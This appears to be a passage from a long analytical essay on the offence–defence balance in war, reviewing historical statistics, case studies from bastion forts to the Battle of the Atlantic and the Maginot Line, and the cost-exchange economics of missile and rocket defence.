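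Other evidence fits this account. No great-power monarch lost his throne after a war between 1648 and the French Revolution, but later rulers who lost wars often did. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975 in which 18.8% of regimes that went to war were violently replaced during the war or within three years of it. Among regimes that started a war and lost it, the share was 44%. Leaders also seem to have become more selective about which wars they started. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and about 74% in the nineteenth century.

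The argument does not settle whether an advantage for attackers makes war more or less likely overall. Such an advantage also rewards whoever strikes first, and short wars may cost less, so war becomes more tempting. Fearon also reports two facts that support the usual theory. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in one data set, 59 were between countries that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance helps the defender. Great powers have also avoided major war with each other since acquiring nuclear weapons, which make conquering a nuclear-armed state close to impossible. However, neighbours may simply have more to quarrel about, and wars between great powers were already becoming rarer long before 1945.

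The comparison between 1648–1789 and 1815–1913 is suggestive, but it covers only two periods, and the later one contains just four wars between great powers. Much else changed between them. The French Revolution made rulers at least partly answerable for the welfare of their people, and the settlement of 1815 resolved many of the disputes that had caused earlier wars. Fearon himself gives the first change a large share of the credit.

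### The real balance and the perceived one

Van Evera reaches the opposite conclusion about war and easy conquest, largely because he measures the balance differently. He tests the theory on Europe since 1789, on China between 722 and 221 BCE, and on the United States since 1789. For Europe he divides the period into eras and estimates, from the historical literature, whether conditions favoured aggressors or defenders in each. He counts weapons and doctrine, but also alliances and the readiness of outside powers to help a victim. He also estimates what leaders believed at the time.

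| Era | Military factors favoured | All factors together favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
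| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In this table, war follows beliefs about the strength of attack and defence more closely than the facts. Beliefs and facts differed most in 1890–1918, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways gave defenders an enormous advantage but most European leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly. If Van Evera is right, a better defence may do little to prevent attacks until potential attackers notice it. Overconfidence in defence can also be dangerous. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union underrated Germany's ability to attack, which Van Evera thinks made them less willing to unite against Hitler.

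But the fit depends heavily on how Van Evera constructed the table. He judged the balance, the beliefs and the amount of war himself, knowing how each era had turned out. Military factors alone fit much less well. They favored defenders in five eras, but the level of war in those eras ranged from low to high. Fearon had already objected to the same approach in Van Evera's earlier dissertation. He argued that including diplomacy makes the theory nearly circular, because it nearly amounts to the claim that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

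The result also depends on where one era ends and the next begins. Between 1890 and 1914, leaders believed in attack as strongly as they ever have, but no two European great powers fought each other. Van Evera groups those 24 years with the First World War in his table and scores the whole era "high". Fearon treats the period as a puzzle for the theory and suggests that leaders hesitated because they expected the loser of a war to lose everything. Van Evera replies that the logic is sound, but that very few policymakers on record gave easy conquest as a reason for caution.

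Van Evera also examines ancient China, where the offense-defense balance changed more. Mass infantry replaced chariots, states introduced conscription, and armies acquired better siege engines. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth, and to one by 221 BCE. Diplomacy and war became more savage over the same period. This is probably the best historical evidence that the balance can move a long way and stay there. However, the falling number of states is partly a measure of war itself, so it is not independent evidence of what caused war.

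Later studies used more formal statistics but did not settle the matter. In *Attack and Conquer?* (2003/4), Karen Ruth Adams separated deterrence, the threat to punish an attacker, from defence, the ability to stop one. Her quantitative analysis supported a link between offensive advantage and attack or conquest. In *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney modelled how many wars and lesser military disputes occurred across the whole international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance between offence and defence have an important effect on either, while other theories of conflict had important explanatory power.

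A system-wide test can miss a real effect because it gives Britain, behind the Channel, the same score as Germany, on an open plain. Even so, the result of Gortzak and colleagues counts against strong versions of the theory, in which the balance is the "master key" to war and peace, because an effect that large should appear even in system-wide data.

Blagden suggests why the totals might move so little. In his account, wars have political causes, and the balance affects whether states think they can act on their motives without losing too much. A large shift towards attack would then produce few wars in a decade when states had little political reason to attack. He also points out that the wars that happened are a skewed sample, because in each of them at least one side thought an attack was worth trying. The sample leaves out the attacks that a strong defence deterred.

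### Six centuries of war deaths

In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued more broadly that the offence–defence balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He adds that computer attacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet since the 1970s, and that biological attacks have not become noticeably more common or more damaging even as the cost of reading a genome has collapsed. He therefore argues that anyone who predicts a radical change needs strong evidence.

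The graph is good evidence against the simple view that each more powerful weapon makes the world steadily deadlier, but it is much weaker evidence about the balance between offense and defense. Deaths per head depend on how often states fight, how long they fight and how many people die in each month of fighting, and these can move in opposite directions, so deaths per head can stay fairly flat even when these factors change sharply. Fearon reports that the strongest states fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about five times a century after Napoleon. Their wars also became far bloodier, with the five great-power wars of the twentieth century averaging 4.3 million battle deaths.

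Fearon's figures also allow a rough check on whether the death rate would reveal a change in the balance. Multiplying his average deaths per head by his number of wars gives about 34 great-power battle deaths a year per 100,000 Europeans in 1648–1789, a period he thinks favoured defence, and about 6 in 1815–1913, which he thinks favoured attack. Both rates are well within the range of Tabarrok's series, which counts deaths differently and varies from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000. A large shift in the balance, accompanied by a large change in deaths, could therefore look like ordinary variation on Tabarrok's graph.

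Bressler and colleagues expect wars to be most destructive when offense has an intermediate advantage. Deaths could therefore rise or fall as attack gets easier, and researchers would not know which change to look for. Better medical treatment also saves wounded soldiers on both sides without making conquest easier, but Fearon notes that it may make rulers more willing to fight.

More direct evidence suggests that the balance between offense and defense did shift. Van Evera describes a sequence in which castles protected the defenders of the late Middle Ages, cannon broke the castles, new fortresses withstood the cannon, and mass armies bypassed the fortresses. Once armies became large enough to man an entire frontier, as in 1914, their size began to help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive the same pattern from their invasion model, in which increasing army size first helps the attacker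 and then the defender. These shifts were significant for the people who lived through them, but they often cancelled out over a century or two, which might be enough to support Tabarrok's claim about the very long run.

Deterrence also makes death rates hard to interpret. Nuclear weapons can kill more people in a day than most wars in the record, but they have contributed almost nothing to war deaths since 1945 because no state has used them. Weapons that governments considered but did not build also add nothing to the count. A low death rate may mean that a technology is harmless or that people are too afraid of it to build or use it, and safety that depends on fear can end suddenly.

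Tabarrok suggests that the stability he sees arises because, in practice, every attacker is also a defender, though he describes this explanation as underdeveloped. An invader has to hold the territory he has taken, and a hacker has to protect his own systems. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore have little effect on relative power, because everyone who gains a stronger attack also becomes more vulnerable to attack.

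That may keep the balance of power steady, but each state now has more reason to strike first. Jervis's security dilemma arises between states that all have to defend themselves, so their shared need for defense seems unlikely to remove it. The explanation is also weakest for attackers with little to protect. A state that conquers a province must garrison it, but a terrorist who expects to die in the attack does not need to hold anything afterwards.

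The evidence from computing has a similar gap. People put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. If defence had been much worse, firms would have kept more of their business on paper, and losses might still have been a modest share of a much smaller online economy. Defenders also spent more as the stakes rose. Tabarrok reports that the American military budget for cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020. Such spending may explain some of the stability he points to.

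### What survivors can observe

A record of past disasters can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Suppose that war had carried a 20% chance of human extinction in each of the past six centuries. Humanity would have had about a 26% chance of surviving all six, and the survivors would look back on six centuries without an extinction, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

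The objection is weaker for smaller disasters, because survivors can count plagues, lost cities and wars that killed a tenth of a population. A long record with few of these would be some evidence that much larger disasters are unlikely, but it would be good evidence only if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. For most of the period since 1400, nobody had a weapon that could have ended civilisation, so the record before 1945 contains almost no information about how people behave when somebody has one.

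A milder version of the problem affects studies of states. Most of the two hundred Chinese states in Van Evera's example had disappeared by the end of the period. A historian who followed only the survivors would conclude that defence had usually succeeded.

### Deliberate defence in the long-run data

These studies can test whether war or death has followed a trend over centuries, and whether it has varied with a researcher's classification of the offence-defence balance. None of them separates defences that governments set out to develop from those that arose by accident, so they cannot estimate the effect of deliberately speeding up defensive technology. Fearon's method also needs periods of about fifty years to collect enough wars, while a programme meant to give defenders a head start might succeed or fail within five.

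Vauban's fortresses were a deliberate investment in defence by Louis XIV, who wanted secure borders. The wars of the period were frequent, long and bloody, which could count as statistical evidence against the fortresses, but France might have suffered more without them, and Fearon's data cannot show whether it would have. His variance argument suggests that strong fortresses may also have made war safer for a ruler to start, because he could fight on his frontiers with little fear of losing his capital. In 1667 Louis sent his army into Spanish territory, reasoning that it was more convenient to let it live there than to feed it at his subjects' expense.

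## Military case histories of deliberate defence

Vauban's fortresses were a late form of a design that Italian engineers developed more than a century earlier, after siege cannon made castles easy to take. Their work is the first of four cases in which a state or alliance built a defence against a threat it anticipated. In the other three, Britain prepared for German bombers, the Allies fought German submarines in the Atlantic, and France fortified its border with Germany.

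### Bastion forts

Medieval builders made castle walls high and fairly thin because they mainly feared ladders and stone-throwing machines. But a high wall is an easy target for cannon, and when it collapses, the rubble gives attackers a ramp. By the mid-fifteenth century, French guns were taking English-held castles one after another. In 1494, Charles VIII of France brought mobile bronze cannon into Italy, where some strongholds fell within hours or days.

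Engineers responded with low, very thick walls backed by earth, which absorbed the shot. They also replaced round towers with bastions, which are projections shaped like arrowheads. Attackers could shelter just in front of a round tower because defenders on the wall could not fire at the ground there. A bastion's sides were straight, so gunners on the neighbouring bastions could fire along the whole length of each side.

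The first versions were improvised. When French and Florentine guns breached the wall of Pisa in 1500, the Pisans had already dug a ditch and raised an earth bank behind the wall, and the assault failed. Permanent bastioned walls took much longer to build. The small Tuscan town of Grosseto needed 28 years, from 1565 to 1593, and four successive architects to finish about three kilometres of wall with six bastions.

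Building such walls could ruin a state. The republic of Siena, which then ruled Grosseto, began refortifying its towns in the early 1550s. The work used up money and labour that the republic also needed for an army, and much of it was unfinished when the enemy arrived. Siena surrendered in 1555, and Cosimo de' Medici, one of the victors, built Grosseto's new walls.

The best available measure of success is how long a town held out. Constantinople had some of the strongest medieval walls in Europe, but it fell to Ottoman cannon in less than eight weeks in 1453. Famagusta in Cyprus, which Venice had refortified, held out against a much larger Ottoman army for 11 months in 1570–71 before it surrendered. These two sieges are weak evidence because supplies and troop numbers also differed, but they fit the general view that the new forts made conquest much slower.

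Attackers adapted by approaching the walls through zigzag trenches, or by surrounding a town and starving it. Vauban was as good at taking fortresses as at building them. At Maastricht in 1673, his men dug a series of trenches parallel to the walls, each closer than the last, and the town fell in under two weeks. Bastions restored much of the defender's advantage, but a determined attacker with enough men and money could still get in.

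### British air defence, 1935–40

In June 1917 German bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London. The government put the capital's guns and fighters under one commander, E. B. Ashmore, who improved the telephone lines between observers and his operations centre. After his defences turned back two raids that August, the Germans switched to night bombing. In *'Despised and Neglected'?*, Group Captain John Alexander argues that Britain developed this system almost continuously from 1922 until 1940, and that radar was a late addition to it.

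The system lacked early warning. Planners in the 1920s had to leave 35 miles between the coast and their main fighter zone, because bombers would cover that distance while the fighters took off and climbed to 14,000 feet. Faster bombers would require a wider gap, but London's closeness to the sea limited the room available.

In late 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists to look for better air defences. By May 1935 a small team at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, was testing ways to detect aircraft by radio, with a first-year budget of £12,300. According to the official history *Operational Research in the R.A.F.*, the team could detect aircraft 39 miles away by the end of July. Five stations were ready in 1938. By 1940 the main stations stood about 30 miles apart and had an average range of about 80 miles, which gave some 19 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles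 an hour.

Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, described in his official despatch how the whole system turned a radar echo into an interception. Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, gives these steps:

1. Radar stations reported aircraft approaching over the sea by telephone to a "filter room" at his headquarters.
2. Staff there removed surplus reports, worked out which aircraft were British, and passed the resulting tracks to regional group headquarters and to the local sectors below them.
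3. Once the raiders crossed the coast, where radar no longer helped, volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked them by eye and ear.
4. The group commander chose which sector should meet a raid and with how many fighters.
5. The sector controller, who could also follow his own fighters by their radio signals, directed them by voice until they saw the enemy.

Radar alone would have been a poor guide. The main stations could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, and their estimates of numbers were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400%. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War (2015)*, a study of wartime radar and atomic weapons, argues that Germany led in radar technology but that Britain had done more by 1939 to use it in operations. In 1936, two years before the five stations were ready, the RAF began trials at Biggin Hill airfield to learn how controllers could use radar information. The trials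 lasted between eighteen months and two years. In another study, airmen who had operated the sets for a few hours a day over six months did better than the scientists who had developed them.

Dowding says the system took about four years to build, and it was still incomplete when the fighting began. He had asked in February 1940 for better coverage of southern and western England, but approval came only in May, a few weeks before Germany gained airfields in France. Pilots needed about a year of training before they could face enemy fighters, so nobody could make up a shortage during the battle. By September Dowding was taking experienced pilots from quiet areas to keep the squadrons in the south-east going.

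The RAF believed that it had destroyed 2,692 German aircraft between 10 July and 31 October 1940. German records showed 1,733 lost and 643 damaged, according to Devitt (2020) in *Citizen Airman 2*. The RAF lost 1,250 aircraft, including 1,017 fighters, according to NZHistory. Germany therefore lost about 1.7 aircraft for each British fighter lost, compared with the 2.6 implied by the RAF's wartime claims. This gave the defender a clear but fairly narrow advantage in a battle fought mostly over its own territory.

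Figures for interception are less reliable. In exercises in 1931, ground controllers without radar got fighters to 83% of the daylight raids on London, according to Alexander. The figure for 1940 is often given as about 90%, but Dowding himself says only that his controllers succeeded on "a good percentage of occasions by day". Lancaster University cites an estimate that radar made interception ten times as likely and that operational research, the scientific study of how forces use their equipment, then doubled the chance. A success rate can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, so this estimate must refer to something much harder than the 1931 exercises. None of these figures can isolate radar's contribution.

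The Germans kept changing their methods. They timed a second attack for when British fighters would be short of fuel, sent formations that turned back before the coast, and moved their escorts closer to the bombers. They badly damaged three radar stations but put none permanently out of action. They also seriously damaged the fighter airfields, then shifted to other targets before, in Dowding's view, they realised how well the attacks were working.

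In October the Germans sent bomb-carrying fighters at very high altitude, where radar and observers often missed them or reported them too late. Dowding had to keep patrols in the air, although his system was meant mainly to let fighters wait on the ground until needed. The raids did little damage, and the Germans gave them up by the end of the month.

Historians disagree about how close the Battle of Britain was. Alexander cites John Ferris, who thinks Britain's long preparation made it a walk-over. Dowding called the situation "critical in the extreme" and objected to an official pamphlet that said his squadrons had ended the battle stronger than they began it. Ferris and Dowding could both be right. Germany may have had little chance of winning, but Dowding was running out of trained pilots and could not have known that.

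### Bombing at night

The most successful German response was to bomb after dark, as in 1917. By day, a controller only had to bring a fighter within four or five miles of a bomber, but at night the pilot had to get within one or two hundred yards to see it, unless a searchlight was holding it. Searchlights relied on sound locators, and the sound of a fast, high bomber arrived too late to show where it was.

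Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, records in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) that the defences claimed 79 night bombers in September and October 1940, about 0.5% of the sorties the Germans were believed to have flown. On 14 November nearly 500 aircraft attacked Coventry and killed 380 people. British fighters flew 123 sorties that night without a conclusive combat, and anti-aircraft gunners claimed two bombers.

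The RAF began developing a radar small enough for a fighter in 1936 but interrupted the work to give priority to daylight defence. This radar had a range of about three miles at best, so a controller still had to guide the fighter close to a bomber. New ground radars that could follow both aircraft over land arrived early in 1941. In March the defences claimed 43 night bombers, half of them credited to fighters. On 10 May they claimed 28, about 5% of the attacking force.

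Raising a constant loss rate from 0.5% to 5% per raid cuts a bomber crew's chance of surviving 30 raids from 86% to 21%. But 10 May was exceptional. Visibility was good, and pilots of single-engined fighters, who searched mainly by eye, made 19 of the 28 claims.

The night raids largely ended that month because Germany was moving its bombers east to invade the Soviet Union. Douglas was confident that his defences would soon have inflicted enough losses to stop the raids, but he admitted that they had not yet done so. By then the bombing had killed around 40,000 civilians. Better night defences saved lives, but they arrived too late to prevent most of the harm.

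### The Battle of the Atlantic

In the Second World War, Britain depended on imported food, fuel and weapons, and German submarines, called U-boats, tried to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. The Royal Navy had learned in the First World War to defend merchant ships by grouping them into escorted convoys, and it did so again from 1939. It also had sonar, which locates a submerged submarine by bouncing sound off it.

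The U-boats responded by attacking in groups, on the surface, where sonar was of little use, and at night, when their low hulls were hard to see. From June to December 1940 they sank about 1.75 million tons of shipping and lost only nine boats.

The Allies added several defences over the next three years. In 1941, warships began to carry short-wave radar, which could detect a surfaced U-boat in the dark. British codebreakers read much of the U-boats' radio traffic from the middle of that year, so the Admiralty could steer convoys away from them. Long-range aircraft forced U-boats to dive, which made them too slow to keep up with a convoy.

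The Germans responded to each of these gains. In February 1942 the U-boat service adopted a more complicated cipher machine, and for ten months Allied codebreakers could not read most of its traffic. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher. The U-boats also acquired receivers that detected the older aircraft radar and gave them time to dive. These receivers became much less useful in early 1943, when Allied aircraft began carrying shorter-wavelength radar.

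U-boat commanders could also move to less defended waters. After the United States entered the war, they sank hundreds of ships off its coast and in the Caribbean, where merchant ships still sailed alone. When the Americans organised convoys there, the U-boats moved back to the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the reach of most aircraft. A few dozen modified bombers were enough to close this gap in air cover. The first had been flying since 1941, but the Allies were slow to assign more to the Atlantic because other commands wanted them.

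The balance changed abruptly in the spring of 1943. (Histories differ by one or two on the number of U-boats lost in some months.)

| | Shipping sunk by U-boats (tons) | U-boats lost | Tons sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 1940, monthly average | 251,000 | 1.3 | 195,000 |
| February 1943 | 359,000 | 19 | 19,000 |
| March 1943 | 627,000 | 15 | 42,000 |
| April 1943 | 328,000 | 15 | 22,000 |
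| May 1943 | 265,000 | 41 | 6,500 |
| June 1943 | 96,000 | 17 | 5,600 |
| July 1943 | 252,000 | 37 | 6,800 |

The last column comes closest to measuring the offence–defence balance, because it compares the attacker's gains with his losses. The figure fell by more than 80% between March and May, and stayed low in July even though sinkings rose again. On 24 May the German navy withdrew its U-boats from the main North Atlantic convoy routes.

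One escort group's results improved quickly between two convoys. Convoy ONS 5 met about 40 U-boats in late April and early May and lost 13 of its 42 ships, though the attackers lost seven submarines. On the final night of fighting, the U-boats could not see through the fog, but the escorts could still find them by radar. Two weeks later, 25 U-boats gathered around convoy SC 130, but they sank none of its 37 ships and lost three submarines.

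The comparison is imperfect because SC 130 had better air cover and storms had scattered ONS 5. Radar, aircraft, codebreaking and training all improved within a few months, and more escorts became available, so no one can tell from monthly totals how much each change contributed. By 1943 American shipyards were also building merchant ships faster than U-boats could sink them, which reduced the harm from each sinking but did not protect ships from attack.

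Some improvements needed no new equipment. Lancaster University recounts that photographs showed aircrews were dropping their bombs an average of 60 yards ahead of a U-boat's conning tower. They were following instructions to allow for the submarine's forward movement, but they were allowing too much. When the crews began aiming at the tower, the error disappeared.

The U-boats returned that September with torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. Within weeks, escorts were towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away. Germany later fitted submarines with breathing tubes so they could stay submerged, which made them safer but slower. The U-boats remained dangerous until 1945, but they never again came close to cutting the Atlantic route. Of the four defences, this one held up best as the attacker repeatedly adapted to it.

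### The Maginot Line

France had lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and had a smaller population than Germany. It expected a shortage of recruits in the late 1930s because few children had been born during the war. Fortifications would let fewer men hold the German border and give the army time to mobilise. In January 1930 parliament voted 2.9 billion francs for a line of underground forts, later named after the war minister André Maginot. Most of the main works were ready by the middle of the decade, though the cost had risen well above the original budget.

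The Maginot Line ended near the Belgian border. Belgium was then an ally, and a wall along its frontier would have suggested that France meant to abandon it. The ground in the north was also wet and built-up. French planners expected the forts to push a German attack into Belgium, where France's best mobile forces would meet it.

In May 1940 Allied forces advanced into Belgium as planned. The main German attack came further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and crossed the Meuse at Sedan, just beyond the end of the Maginot Line's strong fortifications. German tanks reached the Channel a week later and cut off the Allied armies in the north.

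The forts themselves did well. The Germans captured a small one, La Ferté, near the western end of the line, and its whole garrison of about 100 men died. They took none of the largest forts by assault, and some garrisons were still holding out when France signed an armistice. In the Alps, where separate forts guarded the border, the French stopped an Italian invasion. About 40 French and more than 600 Italian soldiers died there. The main line was less secure where it depended on ordinary troops between the forts. When France withdrew many of these troops in June, German units broke through the gaps.

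Bypassing is a counter-adaptation in which an attacker leaves a defence intact and reaches his goal another way. How much it helps him depends on his next-best option. If he values his best route at 100 and the next at 90, a perfect defence of the first leaves him only 10 worse off. If the next route is worth only 20, he is 80 worse off.

By this measure, British daylight defence achieved a lot even though the bombers came back at night. Germany could still kill civilians and damage factories, but night raids could not win the air control it wanted for an invasion. The Maginot Line probably denied Germany much less, because the route through the Ardennes was such a good alternative.

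Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 might have gone much worse if France had guarded the area properly. The Maginot Line was supposed to free troops to do this, yet France kept roughly twice as many divisions on and behind the line as Germany placed opposite it. France's deployment of its troops therefore deserves more of the blame for the defeat than the forts do.

### How far the cases support defensive acceleration

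All four defences were deliberate, which makes them more relevant than the long-run statistics on war. British air defence and the Atlantic campaign are the best evidence that a government can speed up a defence and gain from it. In both, the defenders knew what the attacker wanted, could measure their own performance, and changed their methods within weeks or months. Fortress builders could do little of this because a wall takes years to build and cannot move.

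It is harder to show that the defence reduced harm. Dowding thought that Germany would have invaded if his fighters had failed, but an invasion fleet would also have had to get past the Royal Navy. A defence can also protect one country while harming another. Alexander argues that Britain's defensive strategy helped to win the Battle of Britain but also contributed to the fall of France, which made the battle necessary. In May 1940 Dowding fought hard to stop sending fighters to France, and he later listed the paralysis of France's own fighters among the important causes of its collapse. He was probably right to keep his squadrons at home, but a history that begins in July 1940 leaves out the harm to France.

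The choice of cases is biased as well. People write about radar because it worked and about the Maginot Line because France fell. Few remember the defences that did nothing. Douglas's report includes some of these. In January 1941 the RAF released 1,252 balloons carrying explosives into the path of about 60 bombers, with no visible effect. A squadron that spread mines in the air was credited with two aircraft in about a year. Aircraft carrying searchlights did well in trials but were too slow by the time they met the enemy. Anyone who judged wartime defensive research by radar alone would greatly overestimate what it usually achieved. The record is also biased in the other direction because, as Blagden points out about wars, the attacks a defence deters never enter the sample.

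Radar also shows how hard it is to choose a defence in advance. In 1928 an official British committee concluded that listening for aircraft was the only method of detection with any hope of success. As late as December 1934 the Air Ministry was planning a network of sound detectors around the Thames Estuary, although earlier detectors had often picked up aircraft only when they were five miles away. If Britain had put more money into its leading defensive technology that year, it would have bought more sound detectors.

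## Missile and drone defence: performance and cost

An interceptor missile can be used only once, whereas a British fighter that shot down a bomber in 1940 could land and fight again. Interceptors also often cost more than the weapons they destroy. Arguments about missile defence therefore tend to begin with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one more attack divided by the cost of making that attack. When the ratio is above 1, an attacker can force the defender to spend more than the attacker does.

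### Working out the cost-exchange ratio

Suppose an attacker builds ballistic missiles for $2 million each, an invented price. The defender fires THAAD interceptors, an American type that destroys such missiles late in their flight. A May article in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives their price as $15.5 million each. Dividing one price by the other gives a ratio of about 8, but this is too low because interceptors sometimes miss. If the defender fires n interceptors at once, each costs c, and each has an independent chance P of destroying the target, then

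cost per missile stopped = n × c / [1 − (1 − P)ⁿ]

With P at 80%, the results depend heavily on how the defender fires.

| Firing rule | Missiles stopped | Interceptors used per missile | Cost per missile stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor | 80% | 1 | $19.4 million | 9.7 |
| Two at once | 96% | 2 | $32.3 million | 16 |
| A second only if the first misses | 96% | 1.2 | $19.4 million | 9.7 |
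| Three at once | 99.2% | 3 | $46.9 million | 23 |

Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses costs 40% less than firing two at once, but the defender needs enough time for a second shot. The last few interceptions also cost more than the average. Firing two at once instead of one costs another $15.5 million per incoming missile and stops an extra 16 missiles in every hundred, so each extra missile stopped costs about $97 million.

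### The value of what the interceptor protects

Intercepting a missile can still be worth the money at a ratio of 16. If the missile would destroy a $500 million power station, spending $31 million on two interceptors prevents an expected loss of $480 million.

After its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel's defence ministry estimated that its defences had intercepted 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles and prevented $15 billion in damage, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel. Iran fired roughly 525 missiles, so the estimate implies about $33 million in prevented damage per interception, slightly more than the price of two THAAD interceptors. Most of the interceptors used were cheaper than THAADs, and the figure excludes the lives saved. However, the ministry develops these systems and promotes their export, and nobody can know exactly where the intercepted missiles would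 have landed.

Whether it is worth firing an interceptor depends on the value of the target. Defenders can use the cost-exchange ratio to help estimate how long they can keep firing. A rich country can tolerate a bad ratio against a poor one for years if its factories can produce interceptors fast enough.

### The anti-ballistic-missile debate

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow, and Americans argued over whether to defend their own cities. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin warned that an attacker could defeat an expensive defence with cheap decoys. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought each side would respond to the other's defences by adding missiles. When he pressed this on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that weapons that protect people could hardly cause an arms race.

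The United States was already developing a response, and from 1970 it deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. Suppose a missile with one warhead costs $50 million and a missile with ten costs $100 million. The attacker's cost per warhead falls from $50 million to $10 million, but the defender needs as many interceptors per warhead as before, so the cost-exchange ratio becomes five times worse for the defender. Moscow's defences were only part of the reason for multiple warheads, which were also a cheap way to cover more targets.

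The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States finished its site in North Dakota and closed it within months. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The treaty probably spared both sides a costly race in defences, but both kept adding long-range warheads for more than a decade after signing it.

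In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Two years later his adviser Paul Nitze set two conditions for deploying any defence it produced. The defence had to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than adding the offence needed to overcome it. The second condition requires a cost-exchange ratio below 1 for the next missile, whatever the average. The programme spent about $30 billion over ten years without deploying a shield. The defence news site TWZ, in *7,800 Interceptors In Space*, attributes the failure of the programme's space weapons largely to technical problems and high costs.

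### How many warheads can get through?

A defence that stops 90% of a hundred incoming weapons lets ten through. If those are small rockets, people in shelters will survive most of the explosions, but ten nuclear warheads could destroy ten cities.

If a defence stops each warhead independently with probability s, the chance that it stops all N of them is s to the power N. At 96% per warhead, the chance of stopping all of a hundred warheads is under 2%. An even chance of stopping all hundred requires a rate of 99.3%. Against 1,500 warheads, roughly the number Russia keeps deployed on long-range weapons, a 99% defence would let 15 through on average.

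In practice, interceptor failures are unlikely to be independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all of them, which makes both perfect success and total failure more likely than the formula predicts. Tests against a few targets would reveal little about how often interceptors fail together.

A nuclear defence that lets some missiles through can still be useful. It might stop the one or two missiles that a small nuclear power could launch. It might also protect missile silos, since a country that only wants to be able to retaliate can still do so after losing half of them. President Nixon redirected the American system towards protecting silos in 1969.

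### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would stop only a tenth of a full attack. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 95% of the warheads on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 50. A shield too weak to protect a country from a surprise attack may therefore still protect one that strikes first, which is why Nielsen counts missile defence among the hard cases for classifying technologies.

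A state that builds missile defences may intend only to protect itself, but its rival has little reason to rely on that. Blagden describes a pessimistic school of international relations theorists who argue that an aggressor has every reason to choose weapons that look defensive. The rival may respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them at the first warning.

A rival may also act before a missile shield is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that advanced AI could provoke the same response. The "superweapons" they say AI might make possible include a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to strike back, and ways of finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers. The combination is more dangerous than the shield alone, because hidden launchers now make a disarming first strike so hard. Deliberately accelerating this kind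 of defence could make nuclear war more likely.

### Iron Dome

The record against conventional rockets is much better. Israel began developing Iron Dome after Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, fired about 4,000 rockets at it in 2006, and the system made its first interception in 2011. According to Janes, a defence information company, Iron Dome mainly deals with artillery rockets and drones, while David's Sling was designed for shorter-range ballistic missiles. Israel's Arrow interceptors handle long-range ballistic missiles.

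The Israeli military reported that Iron Dome intercepted about 84% of the rockets it engaged in November 2012, about 90% in May 2021 and about 97% in August 2022. These percentages exclude rockets that the system let fall on open ground. Theodore Postol, a physicist who studied videos of the 2012 interceptions, argued that the true rate was far lower because many interceptors approached at angles from which they were unlikely to destroy the warhead. Israeli officials rejected this, and outsiders do not have the radar data that would settle the dispute.

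Outside estimates put an Iron Dome interceptor at roughly $40,000 to $100,000, while a simple rocket may cost $1,000 or less. If an interceptor costs $50,000 and succeeds 90% of the time, the cost-exchange ratio against a $1,000 rocket is 56. But if only a quarter of the rockets threaten anything valuable and the system ignores the rest, the attacker has to build four rockets for each one the system engages, and the ratio falls to 14. Better prediction of where rockets will land can therefore save as much money as a much cheaper interceptor.

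The system also had limits unrelated to its accuracy. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fired thousands of rockets at Israel while its gunmen broke through the border fence from Gaza. The gunmen killed most of the roughly 1,200 victims.

### Iranian attacks on Israel

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with more than 300 drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, and fired about 200 ballistic missiles that October. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that about a tenth of the October missiles failed on their own, because Israel counted only about 180 arriving. Counting launches instead of arrivals can therefore overstate how many missiles a defence stopped.

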